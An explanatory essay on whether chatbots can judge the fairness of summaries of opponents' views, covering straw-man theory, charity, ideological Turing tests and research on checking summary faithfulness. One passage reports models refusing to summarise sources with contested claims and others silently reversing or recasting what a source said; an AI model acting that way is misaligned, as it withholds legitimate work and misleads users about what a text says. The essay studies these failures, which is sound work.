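# Can language models reliably judge whether a summary of an opponent's position is fair?

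## What makes a summary of an opponent's position fair?

People who disagree often complain about how the other side describes their views. Some now ask a chatbot to judge a description. A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions using a language model, which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Someone pastes in what one side wrote, adds a summary of it, and asks, "Is this fair?" That person may have written the summary and want to check it before publishing, or the other side may have written it about that person's views. The *holder* is the person or group whose position the summary describes. The *asker* is whoever puts the question to the model, and is often a party to the dispute.

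A *model judge* is a language model used to score, label or compare texts. It usually judges summaries in one of two ways. In a *single rating*, it reads one summary and gives it a score, say from 1 to 5, or a label such as "fair" or "unfair". The score depends on how the model applies the scale. In a *paired comparison*, it reads two summaries of the same text and picks the better one, which can leave unclear whether both are bad.

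A model's verdict can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the summary. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to favour the asker's side or opinion more than the evidence supports. *Position bias* is a change of verdict caused only by the order in which the model sees the texts. *Blinding* means removing from the prompt (the text the asker types in) anything that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as who is asking. Researchers who compare a model's verdicts with people's often report *kappa*, a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance level.

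"Fair" has no settled meaning, though all of this presupposes one. The word covers several requirements, and a summary can meet one while failing another.

### Five standards and one short text

Suppose that a columnist writes this about rent control, the legal limiting of rents:

> Most studies find that rent control reduces new construction. Short caps after a sudden shock can still protect sitting tenants, and I would support them.

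A summary of her view is *faithful* if the source text supports everything in it. It has good *coverage* if it includes what matters most in the text. It preserves her *qualifications* if it keeps the words that limit her claims, such as "most", "short" and "after a sudden shock", at least in some form. It is *charitable* if it takes the most reasonable reading where the source allows several. It has her *acceptance* if she would agree, on reading it, that it describes her view. Unlike the other criteria, acceptance depends on how a person reacts, which a model can only predict.

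| Summary | Main failures |
|---|---|
| "She notes that most studies find rent control cuts building, but she would back short caps after a sudden shock to protect existing tenants." | None |
| "She opposes rent control." | Faithfulness, qualifications |
| "She puts developers before tenants." | Faithfulness, charity, acceptance |
| "She supports rent caps." | Qualifications, coverage |
| "She notes that most studies find rent control cuts building, but she backs short caps after a sudden shock: they can protect existing tenants, and builders who know that the caps will end carry on building." | Faithfulness |

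The passage partly supports the summary "She opposes rent control." Her word "still" marks the short caps as an exception to a general reservation, so a reader may well infer that she generally opposes rent control. But she never wrote that, and she endorses one form of it. "She puts developers before tenants" is worse, because she wrote nothing about her priorities, and tenants are the only people whose protection she mentions. A reader could reach that summary only by treating her remark about construction as a remark about builders' profits, when the usual worry is that less construction means fewer homes.

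The summary "She supports rent caps" is hard to judge because she does support some caps. Someone who checked only whether the source supports the sentence might accept it, but readers would think she favours the policy whose costs she describes first. So being faithful to the source isn't enough to make a summary fair.

She might like the longest summary in the table, but it is unfaithful because it adds a reason she never gave. The reason is quite a good one, since it answers the objection that her own first sentence invites. This makes the summary a *steelman*, a version of a position that is stronger than the holder's own statement of it.

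### Straw men and their relatives

Philosophers of argument have studied unfair summaries mostly as *straw men*, distorted versions of a position that are easier to attack than the real one. Douglas Walton, in *The straw man fallacy* (1996), starts from three conditions in a textbook by Johnson and Blair: a critic attributes a view to an opponent, the opponent's real view is different, and the critic attacks the attributed view as though the opponent held it. Walton then defines a position as a set of *commitments*, the propositions a person has taken on through what they asserted or asked in a discussion, as distinct from their private beliefs. He treats the person's exact words, in their proper context, as the final evidence for these commitments.

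On this account, misrepresenting someone is a straw man only if the critic uses the misrepresentation to refute or criticise them. A summary can be inaccurate, but nobody can tell from the summary alone whether it is a straw man. Users and researchers who ask a model to identify straw men should therefore include the criticism along with the summary.

Many unfair summaries drop the opponent's qualifications. In one of Walton's examples, Bob takes a moderate green position on pollution law, and Arlene replies that people like Bob are committed to eliminating all private property and all industrial manufacturing. A critic can also distort an argument's conclusion, premises or inference, as Walton and Macagno (2019) show with borrowed examples in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*. A citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertisements on radio and television because they encourage teenagers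 to drink, and an industry representative changes the conclusion by answering that you cannot get people to give up drinking. Someone else faults a government policy by citing several scientific studies, and the critic changes a premise by mocking the idea of relying on just one. A speaker explains that a motion failed despite a majority in favour because too few members were present for the vote to count. The critic distorts the inference by lamenting that majority rule no longer applies in parliament, as if the rule had never had exceptions. Walton and Macagno leave open whether this last kind of distortion is a straw man, but it is unfair either way.

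Fairness is harder to judge when a position belongs to a group, such as "environmentalists" or "the left", because there may be no single text to compare the summary with. Walton revives a warning from the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan that a critic may take one premise from some members of a party and another from others, then attribute the resulting conclusion to the whole party, although perhaps every member would deny it. Each premise would match some member's actual words, so checking the premises separately would not reveal the problem.

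An accurate summary can also be unfair if it is a *weak man*, which reports a side's weakest argument or advocate as if it were the whole case. The conference paper *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives the example of a defender of locavorism, the movement for eating local and seasonal produce, who argues that local farming needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, avoids long-distance transport and sustains local economies. A critic replies that the fuel savings in transport are very small and calls the movement's claims ludicrous. The critic may be right about the fuel, but a model judge that saw only the transport argument and the reply could not detect that the other two arguments were missing.

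A *hollow man* is a view that nobody holds. The critic invents it and attributes it to vaguely described opponents, often with the words "some say", so that no one in particular can protest. An *iron man* is a view that someone has unduly improved. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives an example from a 2012 television interview in which Lesley Stahl told the Republican politician Eric Cantor that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor's side denied it. A blogger then supported Cantor by claiming that Reagan's tax cuts outweighed the increases, which is easier to defend but was not the point at issue. This made Stahl look ill-informed although her facts were right, so generosity towards one party can amount to a straw man of that party's critic.

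According to the same paper, an exaggerated or selective report of an opponent's position is a fallacy only when someone uses it to end the discussion early or to portray the opponent as not worth hearing. A teacher may still pick a bad argument for practice, and two friends may dismiss a silly one before turning to better ones.

### Checking a summary against the record

Walton and Macagno offer a nine-step test for a suspected straw man. It starts by identifying the proposition the critic attacks and whether it is supposed to be the opponent's conclusion, a premise or the link between them. The next task is to find the opponent's own words. If nobody has found any, the critic must produce some or the attack fails. Most hollow men fail at this point. If the words exist, the next question is whether the attributed proposition follows from them, or is at least close enough to count as equivalent.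 The answer stands only until someone offers a different interpretation of the original.

"Close enough" leaves a lot of room for disagreement, as a quarrel between two British historians shows. In 1961 Hugh Trevor-Roper wrote a very hostile review of A. J. P. Taylor's book on the origins of the Second World War. Taylor answered with an eleven-row table that set Trevor-Roper's versions of the book's claims beside passages from the book. In one row, Trevor-Roper reports that Taylor thought Western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's demands. In the passage beside it, Taylor cites with approval a German officer's advice that Hitler took account only of deeds, and concludes that the British struck the wrong balance between firmness and conciliation.

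Taylor seems to have won decisively, but Trevor-Roper replied that a summary of a thesis draws on many passages and can't be tied to single quotations, and that Taylor's inconsistencies made his thesis hard to pin down. Walton and Macagno find this reply rhetorically weak but accept its basic point that Taylor's technique is less decisive than it looks. They still recommend the technique as a starting point, which is reasonable because it shows others the evidence so they can dispute it. Someone who pastes three paragraphs of an opponent's book into a chatbot has selected passages as Taylor did, and the model has no other part of the book to judge from.

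Walton and Macagno also thought that software might one day search the original text for related propositions and work out whether there was enough of a match to support the charge of a straw man. In 2019 they treated this as an unsolved technical problem, and people now give chatbots roughly the same task.

### Asking the holder

A critic can also set the record aside and ask whether the holder would recognise the summary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends this in the book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Dennett warns that the thrill of the chase encourages uncharitable interpretation, and that the easy targets it yields are typically irrelevant to the real issues. The remedy is a list of rules that Dennett credits to Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. The wiki article *Rapoport's Rules* gives all four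 in Dennett's wording:

1. Re-express the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target answers, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the target.
4. Only then offer a word of rebuttal or criticism.

Rapoport's first rule applies to summaries, and it requires more than accuracy. The summary should make the position's holder wish they had put it that way. Such a summary is better than what the holder wrote, so the rule encourages steelmanning. Following it also takes a lot of effort. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, remarks that writers in scientific and philosophical debates almost never follow the rule and that in many cases it may not be worth the effort, though it saves a great deal of time for readers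 who are new to a debate.

An *ideological Turing test* checks whether someone can state an opposing view in a way that its holders accept as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a post on Econlib (2011), adapting the name from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The economist Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but not the reverse. In response, Caplan, a libertarian, proposed that he join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. Researchers have since run similar experiments. The test measures how well a person understands a view, not how faithfully a summary represents a text. And because the voters are looking for people who share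 their view, a contestant may do better with the arguments that ordinary holders use than with the best arguments available.

Caplan's post *The ideological turing test* (2011) also provides two small examples of unfair reporting. One reader commented that Caplan's long quotation from Krugman began just after the words "In my experience with these things", which made an impression of some conservatives look like a claim about all of them. If the reader is right, the quotation was misleading even though every word was Krugman's. The second example is an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography's entry for the post. It opens by asserting that liberals understand conservative thought more accurately than conservatives understand liberal thought. That is Krugman's claim, which Caplan quoted in order to dispute it, and he offered to bet money on beating Krugman at the test. The abstract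 stays close to the post's wording but reverses Caplan's position.

People sometimes reject an accurate summary of their position because they have changed their minds or because the view looks bad when stated plainly, so their reaction alone may not settle whether the summary is fair. Walton gives people who are present a privileged say about what they think now, but keeps them bound by what they said before. Marcin Lewiński says more bluntly in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012) that leaving the judgment to the person whose position is being summarized is not a robust method.

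Katharina Stevens (2021) argues in *Fooling the Victim* that people can also make the opposite error, accepting a wrong summary of their own position. Several writers have thought this hardly possible, since nobody can be talked into having meant something they did not mean. In Stevens's main example, set in the early 1970s, a woman named Susan leaves her job because of what would later be called sexual harassment. She has no word for it and tells her father a jumbled story. He answers that there are annoying people at every job, and Susan, who cannot explain it any better, accepts his version of her reasons and begs for her job back. Forgetting can have the same effect, as when someone remembers only the conclusion of a careful argument they once made and trusts another person's account of the rest.

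In a variant of the story, even a sympathetic friend distorts Susan's argument just as badly, by rebuilding it from the friend's own, quite different experience. Because these cases are invented, they show that people can endorse a distorted summary of their own position, but not how often this happens. That is enough reason to treat their acceptance as only one piece of evidence about a summary, to weigh along with the text.

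### How much charity?

Most accounts of fair criticism include some principle of charity, but they differ on how strong it should be. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, contrasts two versions. Under the strong version, interpreters must make an argument as strong as possible, even if that means reworking it considerably. Under the moderate version, which she takes from the philosopher Trudy Govier, they need only assume that the arguer is trying to give good reasons for claims they believe. Stevens goes somewhat further than Govier, arguing that interpreters should assume the reasons are adequate from the arguer's own point of view and that this point of view has some merit. Only the strong version would permit the rent-control steelman, since the columnist's text is clear enough without the extra argument.

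Lewiński points out that a referee who is charitable to one party easily becomes uncharitable to the other. In Lewiński's example, a student says the weekend wasn't that bad because "some of us managed to get a ticket" to a sold-out concert. If "some" means one or more, a single ticket makes the statement true. But in ordinary talk "some" suggests at least three, and a friend may challenge the student on that understanding. A referee who adopts the generous reading must conclude that the friend attacked a straw man, while one who adopts the ordinary reading clears the friend and leaves the student with more to prove.

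Lewiński's solution is to apply charity late. The referee looks first for an unequivocal reading, then for one that both parties can agree on, or, if they cannot be consulted, for one that is generous to both. If doubt remains, the setting decides who gets the benefit of it. In a classroom, it goes to the student making the argument. In a criminal trial or a blind peer review, it goes to the critic, because the prosecutor or the author has to meet a high standard of proof and vague wording should not help them meet it. Oswald and Lewiński conclude in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (2014) that an ungenerous reading is not a straw man as long as it is plausible in its context.

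Walton, by contrast, argues that someone who is not there to reply must get the benefit of the doubt wherever interpretations of their position compete. Lewiński objects that this rule amounts to taking sides. Both have a point, but Walton's rule is the better default for chatbots. Unless the asker holds the position being summarised, the person who does is usually absent and cannot correct the summary, and the model often knows nothing about the setting. An asker preparing a cross-examination has good reason to want the stricter reading, and can ask for it in the prompt.

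The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, because charity matters only where the text is open to interpretation. "She puts developers before tenants" would be unfair in any setting. But the columnist didn't say how long "short" is or how big a shock has to be. In a seminar, it would be ungenerous to summarise her as willing to cap rents "for a few years, whenever prices jump". At a hearing on a draft law, where she would have to give a number of months and define the shock, a legislator could fairly put the same reading to her for a response.

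## How well do people describe and judge views they oppose?

Whether a model judges summaries well enough depends partly on how well people judge them. Psychologists have tested how well people can state an opposing view and, less often, whether they notice when someone else has misstated one. In most of these experiments, people describe what a group such as vegans or Republicans thinks, rather than what one person wrote. The results are therefore better evidence of how well people know their opponents' views than of how faithfully they would summarise an opponent's article.

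### Stating the other side's view

Dawes, Singer and Lemons ran an early experiment on this question in 1972, during the Vietnam War. They asked students who supported the war ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse and statements that a typical dove would endorse. New groups of hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements meant for their own side, including those written by the other side.

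In a passage that Econlib (2013) reprints, the psychologist Clark McCauley reports that hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves as too extreme, along with 11 of 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 statements by hawks and 8 of 40 by other doves. McCauley concludes that doves exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, while hawks showed only a weak tendency to do the same to doves.

Dawes and colleagues offered two possible explanations. People may disregard signs of moderation because these are harder to take in, or they may exaggerate because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. Daniel Kuehn, who commented on the Econlib post, suggested another explanation. The doves may have accurately described the people they consider hawks, but these may not be the people who call themselves hawks.

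In *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) asked American partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the health care law of 2010, and paid them for doing it well. He used language-analysis software as the benchmark for their biases and blind spots. The partisans imitated their opponents poorly and had trouble telling imitations from genuine arguments. But the imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, the opposite of the error found fifty years earlier. A summary can evidently misrepresent people by making them sound milder than they are, and a judge who looks only for exaggeration would miss this.

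Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) got more encouraging results in Britain when they turned Caplan's ideological Turing test into a measurement. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side the writers were on, rated the reasons on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

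The researchers used two pass marks, one absolute and one relative. An imitation met the absolute mark if raters from the side it imitated chose "agree" or "strongly agree", the top two points on the scale. The relative mark was the average rating that raters from that side gave to reasons written by their own members, rounded to the nearest point.

| Writers | Side they imitated | Mean rating of imitations | Mean rating of that side's own reasons | Passed (absolute) | Passed (relative) |
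|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| For vaccines | Against vaccines | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | For vaccines | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

The imitations came close to the genuine reasons, and no group fell more than 0.75 of a point short. The percentages are shares of reasons, so they don't mean that 71% of vegans can pass for non-vegans.

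Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers put them all in the first person and removed the many insults. One writer had described vaccine refusers as idiots who expect to become magnetic, which raters saw as "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." The edits were sensible, since an insult would have revealed that the writer opposed the view, but they mean that the test covers only the content of the reasons and not the insults that come with summaries in real disputes.

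American partisans also did well in an experiment that Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols describe in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019 they had 902 Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers were pretending to belong to the other party. Writers who convinced most readers would get a bonus. Another 746 partisans then read 16 statements each and could earn up to $4 for guessing which were real.

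The readers did no better than chance, even with statements presented as coming from their own party. They believed too many of the statements, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The writers could not predict which of their statements would convince people.

These experiments offer little evidence that people who follow a dispute closely describe the other side better. Politically sophisticated people in Yeomans's experiment were better only at describing their own side. Brand and colleagues found no general advantage for people who often read about a topic or discussed it with opponents. Mastroianni and colleagues found that committed partisans did no better or worse than lukewarm ones. So there is little reason to trust an asker's summary of the other side more because they have argued about the topic for years.

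### Why some studies find misperception and others don't

Much of the evidence that people misperceive their opponents comes from surveys, not imitation tests. Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think sexism exists, for example, and Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) describe a likely cause, which they call "false polarization". People know that their own views on a subject like affirmative action are complex and somewhat ambivalent, but fail to see that their opponents have mixed feelings too, so each side overestimates how far apart they are.

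Mastroianni and colleagues have two doubts about such surveys. Some respondents may use a question about the other side to express dislike of it. Researchers also choose which questions to ask, and probably favour ones they expect to reveal large errors. Nobody can draw a random sample from all possible questions about Republicans, so a researcher who favoured questions that people answer accurately could write as many papers about accurate perceptions.

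The surveys also test different knowledge from an imitation test. Survey respondents estimate how many people on the other side hold a view, whereas imitators have to give one recognisable version of it. Someone may know the usual case for open borders well without knowing how many Democrats accept it. This difference matters for summaries of groups, because "Democrats want open borders" could describe some Democrats' view well but misrepresent the party's.

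Length probably matters too. Most people have heard enough political slogans to fill 100 words, and listing three reasons may be even easier. Caplan originally proposed a much harder test, an hour of questions from people who held the view. Mastroianni and colleagues accept that pretenders might do worse if they had to write 1,000 words or answer questions, but note that genuine partisans might also start to look suspicious. They suggest that the choice of issue may partly explain why their results and those of the British team differ from Yeomans's.

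The same answers can pass or fail depending on the pass mark, as the vegans in the table show most clearly. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about other non-vegans' reasons for not being vegan, rating them 4.49 on average. That rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass the relative mark if it left non-vegans indifferent. Most of the same imitations failed under the absolute mark. The relative mark seems fairer, because it doesn't require vegans to write better reasons than non-vegans do. But non-vegans gave pro-vegan reasons a slightly higher average, 4.55, so agreeing with a reason is not the same as recognising it as one's own side's.

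The choice of pass mark also affects whether passing seems related to how people view their opponents. In the veganism test, 70% of those who passed the absolute mark rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. With the relative mark, the figures were 58% and 56%.

Yeomans and Mastroianni disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In both experiments, people had trouble telling imitations from genuine texts. Yeomans also used software as a benchmark, and by that measure the imitations were poor. Mastroianni's team counted a statement as successful if it fooled human readers. Nichols tested software on those same statements. Several methods did no better than chance, but one statistical model sorted about 70% of the statements correctly, using differences that readers had missed. Adding a language model called BERT improved on that result.

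In May 2024 the team also gave 48 of the statements to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4. It labelled too many of them real, a mistake the human readers also made, but less often. This result is weak evidence about current model judges because GPT-4 is now very old, the sample was small, and the task was to detect pretence rather than judge fairness.

### Spotting a distortion

People who consult a chatbot usually want it to judge an existing summary. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Younis (2026) gave 81 people a very similar task. They read six exchanges about which of two charities should get a donation. In each, one speaker argued for a charity, and the other restated the argument, either faithfully or with a distortion, before replying. Participants then rated how accurately the second speaker had represented the first, on a scale from 1 to 7.

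Readers gave the distortions an average of 2.54 out of 7 and the faithful restatements 4.88. So people can tell the difference when they have both texts in front of them, the topic isn't political and someone asks them directly. The score for faithful restatements was lower than one might expect, less than a point above the midpoint of 4, which meant "undecided". A model judge that gives a fair summary a 5 is therefore in line with these readers.

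Younis then ran three larger experiments with similar exchanges, each with 200 new participants, and did not ask them about accuracy. Participants rated speakers who distorted their opponent's argument 0.39 points less trustworthy and 0.74 points less reasonable than speakers who restated it faithfully, again on seven-point scales. They did not find either kind of speaker significantly more persuasive.

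How carefully people read may depend on what they have at stake. In an experiment that Younis reviews, Bizer and colleagues (2009) asked people to choose between two fictitious political candidates, one of whom used a straw man in some versions. The straw man helped that candidate only when participants believed the election was in a distant state.

Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, tested whether readers' ideology affects how well they spot straw men. Their 20 participants, all left-leaning, read 30 short political exchanges. In 20 of these, the reply attacked a straw man, with 10 replies from the left and 10 from the right. In one, a speaker asks for more help for refugees fleeing war and persecution, and another replies that the country can't let in "anyone and everyone" without background checks. Participants scored the quality of each argument from 1 to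 10, with instructions to ignore their own views, and then explained their scores in an interview. The researchers recorded whether each explanation mentioned the distortion.

Participants mentioned the straw man in fewer than half of the cases, with no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing straw men. But the scores they gave depended heavily on a reply's politics. Left-wing replies scored 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones on average, while using a straw man lowered a reply's score by only 0.85. Left-wing replies with a straw man averaged 6.01, compared with 3.12 for right-wing replies without one.

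The evidence on whether ideology affects people's ability to detect distortions is weak. The experiment had only 20 participants, none of them right-wing, and could easily have missed a real difference. The interviewer asked only why participants had given each score, so some may have noticed a distortion without mentioning it. Seremeta and colleagues doubt that this happened often with right-wing replies, because participants had every reason to justify the low scores they gave them. Ideology's effect on quality scores is much larger and harder to dismiss, and it appeared even though participants had been told to set their opinions aside.

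Taken with Younis's result, this suggests that the wording of the question greatly affects how well people seem to do. A question about accuracy directs readers to compare two texts, while a question about quality lets their opinions on the subject influence their answers. Comparisons between a model and people should therefore use the same question and texts for both. Otherwise, a model that catches 60% of straw men when told to look for them might seem to outperform people who weren't told to look.

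### Whose verdict counts as correct?

Checking whether a person or a model judged a summary correctly requires a correct answer to compare the judgment with. That answer can come from someone who holds the position, from a neutral reader, or from checking the summary against the text. The experiments above use different sources, which would not always give the same answer.

The steelman of the columnist's view on rent control could easily please both her and a neutral reader, but it would fail a check against her text because it adds an argument about builders. Whether a model would be right to approve it therefore depends on which of these three standards is used.

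People know their own position best, but they are not neutral judges of how others describe it. They may accept a distorted account, as Stevens argues, or see hostility in a fair one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 survey in which 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC had a right-wing bias and 9% thought it had a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 50% saw a left-wing bias and 14% a right-wing one. The survey was about a broadcaster, not summaries, but both sides might well reject the same even-handed account of their dispute.

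Neutral readers have no position to defend, but they may be hard to find on a subject like Brexit. Neutral readers who don't care about the subject may read carelessly, as Bizer's participants seem to have done when the election was far away. They may also know too little to notice that a summary has left out a side's best argument. Collecting many human ratings of opinion summaries makes the average rating more stable, but it can't correct an error that most raters share.

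Others can dispute the result of a check against the text, but the check still takes judgment, and even trained coders often disagree about whether a passage contains a straw man. It is still the best place to start when summarizing a particular person's writing, because a claim with no support in the text is unfaithful even if nobody objects to it. The reaction of someone who holds the view is more useful for judging charity and coverage, where the text leaves room for argument.

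When no single text sets out a group's position, its members have to judge whether a summary is fair. One member's rejection is weak evidence that the summary is unfair, since hawks in Dawes's study rejected more than a quarter of the statements that other hawks had written for them. A better test is to mix the summary with genuine statements from the group, show them to several members without saying which is which, and see whether they reject the summary more often than the genuine statements.

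## Can a model tell when a summary departs from its source?

Computer scientists have long written software that checks summaries against their sources, mostly to catch errors in summaries produced by other software. This is the best-studied task similar to asking a chatbot whether a summary of an opponent's position is fair. But the source is usually a news story, a meeting transcript or a court ruling, and the typical error is a wrong name or an invented detail, not a distortion meant to win an argument.

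### Checking one claim at a time

Most current methods split the summary into separate claims, find the source passage that bears on each claim, decide whether the passage supports it, and combine the verdicts into a score. *CHI* (2026), which proposes a newer way of scoring summaries, traces this approach to FActScore, a 2023 tool that broke biographies into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia.

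*Faithful by Design* (2026) uses a simple version on 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three audiences. A small model, trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, compared each sentence of a summary with the whole trial record. Each summary's score was the share of its sentences that the small model gave more than a 50% chance of following from the record.

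The columnist's two sentences on rent control are short enough to check by hand:

| Claim in a summary | Closest words in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "She puts developers before tenants." | None | Not supported |
| "Builders who know that the caps will end carry on building." | None | Not supported |
| "She opposes rent control." | "Most studies find that rent control reduces new construction." | Not supported, though a lenient judge might infer it |
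| "She supports rent caps." | "Short caps after a sudden shock [...] I would support them." | Supported if it means some caps, but not if it means caps in general |

The invented motive is easy to catch because nothing in the source resembles it. "She supports rent caps" is harder to catch because the source contains a close match, and the judge has to notice that the summary omits "short" and "after a sudden shock".

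The procedure wrongly gives a perfect score to another possible summary, "She notes that most studies find rent control reduces new construction." The summary's only claim has word-for-word support, but it leaves out the one policy she says she would support. Every step starts from what the summary contains, so even a better model following the procedure would not detect such an omission.

### One false sentence among several

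How the verdicts are combined in the last step can change the result. The steelman of the columnist's view makes three claims that her text supports and one, about builders, that it doesn't. Averaging the verdicts gives the summary a score of 75%, but under a strict rule, the one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful.

Researchers usually define faithfulness by the strict rule, but the people who label summaries for them often seem to judge a summary by the average of its sentences. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight (downloadable) models judge every sentence of the summaries in four collections. People had already labelled each summary as a whole. The human labels matched the average of a model's sentence verdicts better than they matched the strict rule for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

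Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had judged faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had judged faithful, depending on the collection. A human annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that the source did not support 61 of them.

So a model that agrees closely with human labels may just be as lenient as the people who wrote them. The strict rule suits disputes better, because four accurate sentences don't make up for a fifth that invents a motive. But a score alone is of little use under either rule, since, as *CHI* points out, a summary with three wrong names can get the same score as one with three wrong numbers. The person asking needs to see which claim failed and what the source says instead.

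### How often the verdicts are right

Zhang and colleagues checked the five models' verdicts against a person's on 492 sentences. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. The weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on as many as 29%.

Commercial models do about as well as Qwen at judging whole summaries. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote any unsupported words in 1,835 short news summaries from two older collections. The models' verdicts matched the original human labels 86% to 89% of the time.

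Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. Two members of the team reviewed 141 cases in which the two models and the label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. But the reviewers could read the models' reasons before deciding, and if they disagreed with each other, the models' verdicts counted as votes. Both practices favour the models. However, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are cheap, fast models, and the team switched off their extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on the same summaries. It is unclear whether they would do as well on a summary of an opponent's book, since these news articles averaged fewer than 400 words.

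A judge also has to separate faithfulness from truth, because a faithful summary of an opponent's false claim repeats it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that models often fail to do this when they write summaries themselves. The team used pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the first kind but only 67% of the second. On material such as health misinformation, it openly refused in 47% of cases, while some other models often reported the opposite of what the source claimed, without warning.

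Models summarised political, moral and unsettled scientific claims more faithfully. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, every model summarised at least 87% of these claims faithfully. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, Claude did so for only 31%, partly because it recast documents as fiction, satire or thought experiments. The models were writing summaries rather than judging them, so these results don't show whether a model judge would approve a summary that quietly corrects an opponent's mistake. That risk seems greatest in disputes where one side denies an established fact.

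### Sentences with no single correct verdict

People can sometimes disagree about whether a summary is faithful without any of them being wrong. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, had professional linguists examine 770 sentences from summaries of meetings. The linguists judged 131 sentences (17%) ambiguous, meaning that they had several reasonable readings and were faithful on one but not on another. Agreement on which sentences were ambiguous was good, with a kappa of about 0.73.

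In one of the paper's examples, a news summary reports that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if this means that she spoke after Trump's comments on climate change and after Brexit, but not if it means that Trump commented on both subjects, because the article mentions no comments by him on Brexit. Other sentences are ambiguous because they depend on an unstated inference. For example, whether "She opposes rent control" is faithful depends on whether a general reservation counts as opposition.

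Koupaee and colleagues also tried to improve the verdicts by having copies of Llama 3 70B debate each other. They told two copies that the summary was faithful and two that it was unfaithful, whatever the truth. The four then debated for up to three rounds and could change their verdicts. If they still disagreed, further copies read the arguments and voted. The researchers tried this because they had observed that models can often explain what is wrong with a summary once told it is unfaithful, even if they missed the error before.

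The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%. A single copy scored between 56% and 68% on four collections, and the debate raised this to between 67% and 75%. Most of the improvement came from the assigned starting positions. Without them, the debate was about as accurate as asking one copy several times and taking the most common answer. The debate also produced more false alarms, which matters to anyone who might use one to accuse somebody of misrepresentation.

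The arguments also helped identify ambiguous sentences. A copy of Llama 3 that read them told ambiguous sentences from clear ones with a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 59% for a copy that had only a list of types of ambiguity. Asking about the same summary 41 times and looking for an even split in the answers achieved 52%, barely better than guessing. So a chatbot may give the same verdict every time on a sentence that people could fairly read another way. Llama 3 is an old model, and a stronger one might gain less from debating itself.

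### Finding what a summary leaves out

A check for missing exceptions has to start from the source. The software splits the source into claims and looks for each one in the summary. But every summary leaves out most of its source, so someone must first decide which claims matter.

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) measure how much of an argument's important content a summary covers, using a method they call Argument Representation Coverage. Human annotators first mark the important parts of the argument, which in a court ruling are the issue, the reasons and the conclusion. GPT-4o breaks each part into small facts, and a model judge labels each fact as covered, missing or misstated. Each part's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers, and the overall score is the average over the parts.

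In their example, a court upholds a warrant to search a house for weapons from an attempted armed robbery. The summary mentions the warrant but not the weapons or the robbery, so it covers one of the three facts about the issue. It also covers one of the three facts about the judge's reasoning and all of the conclusion, which gives it an overall score of 0.56.

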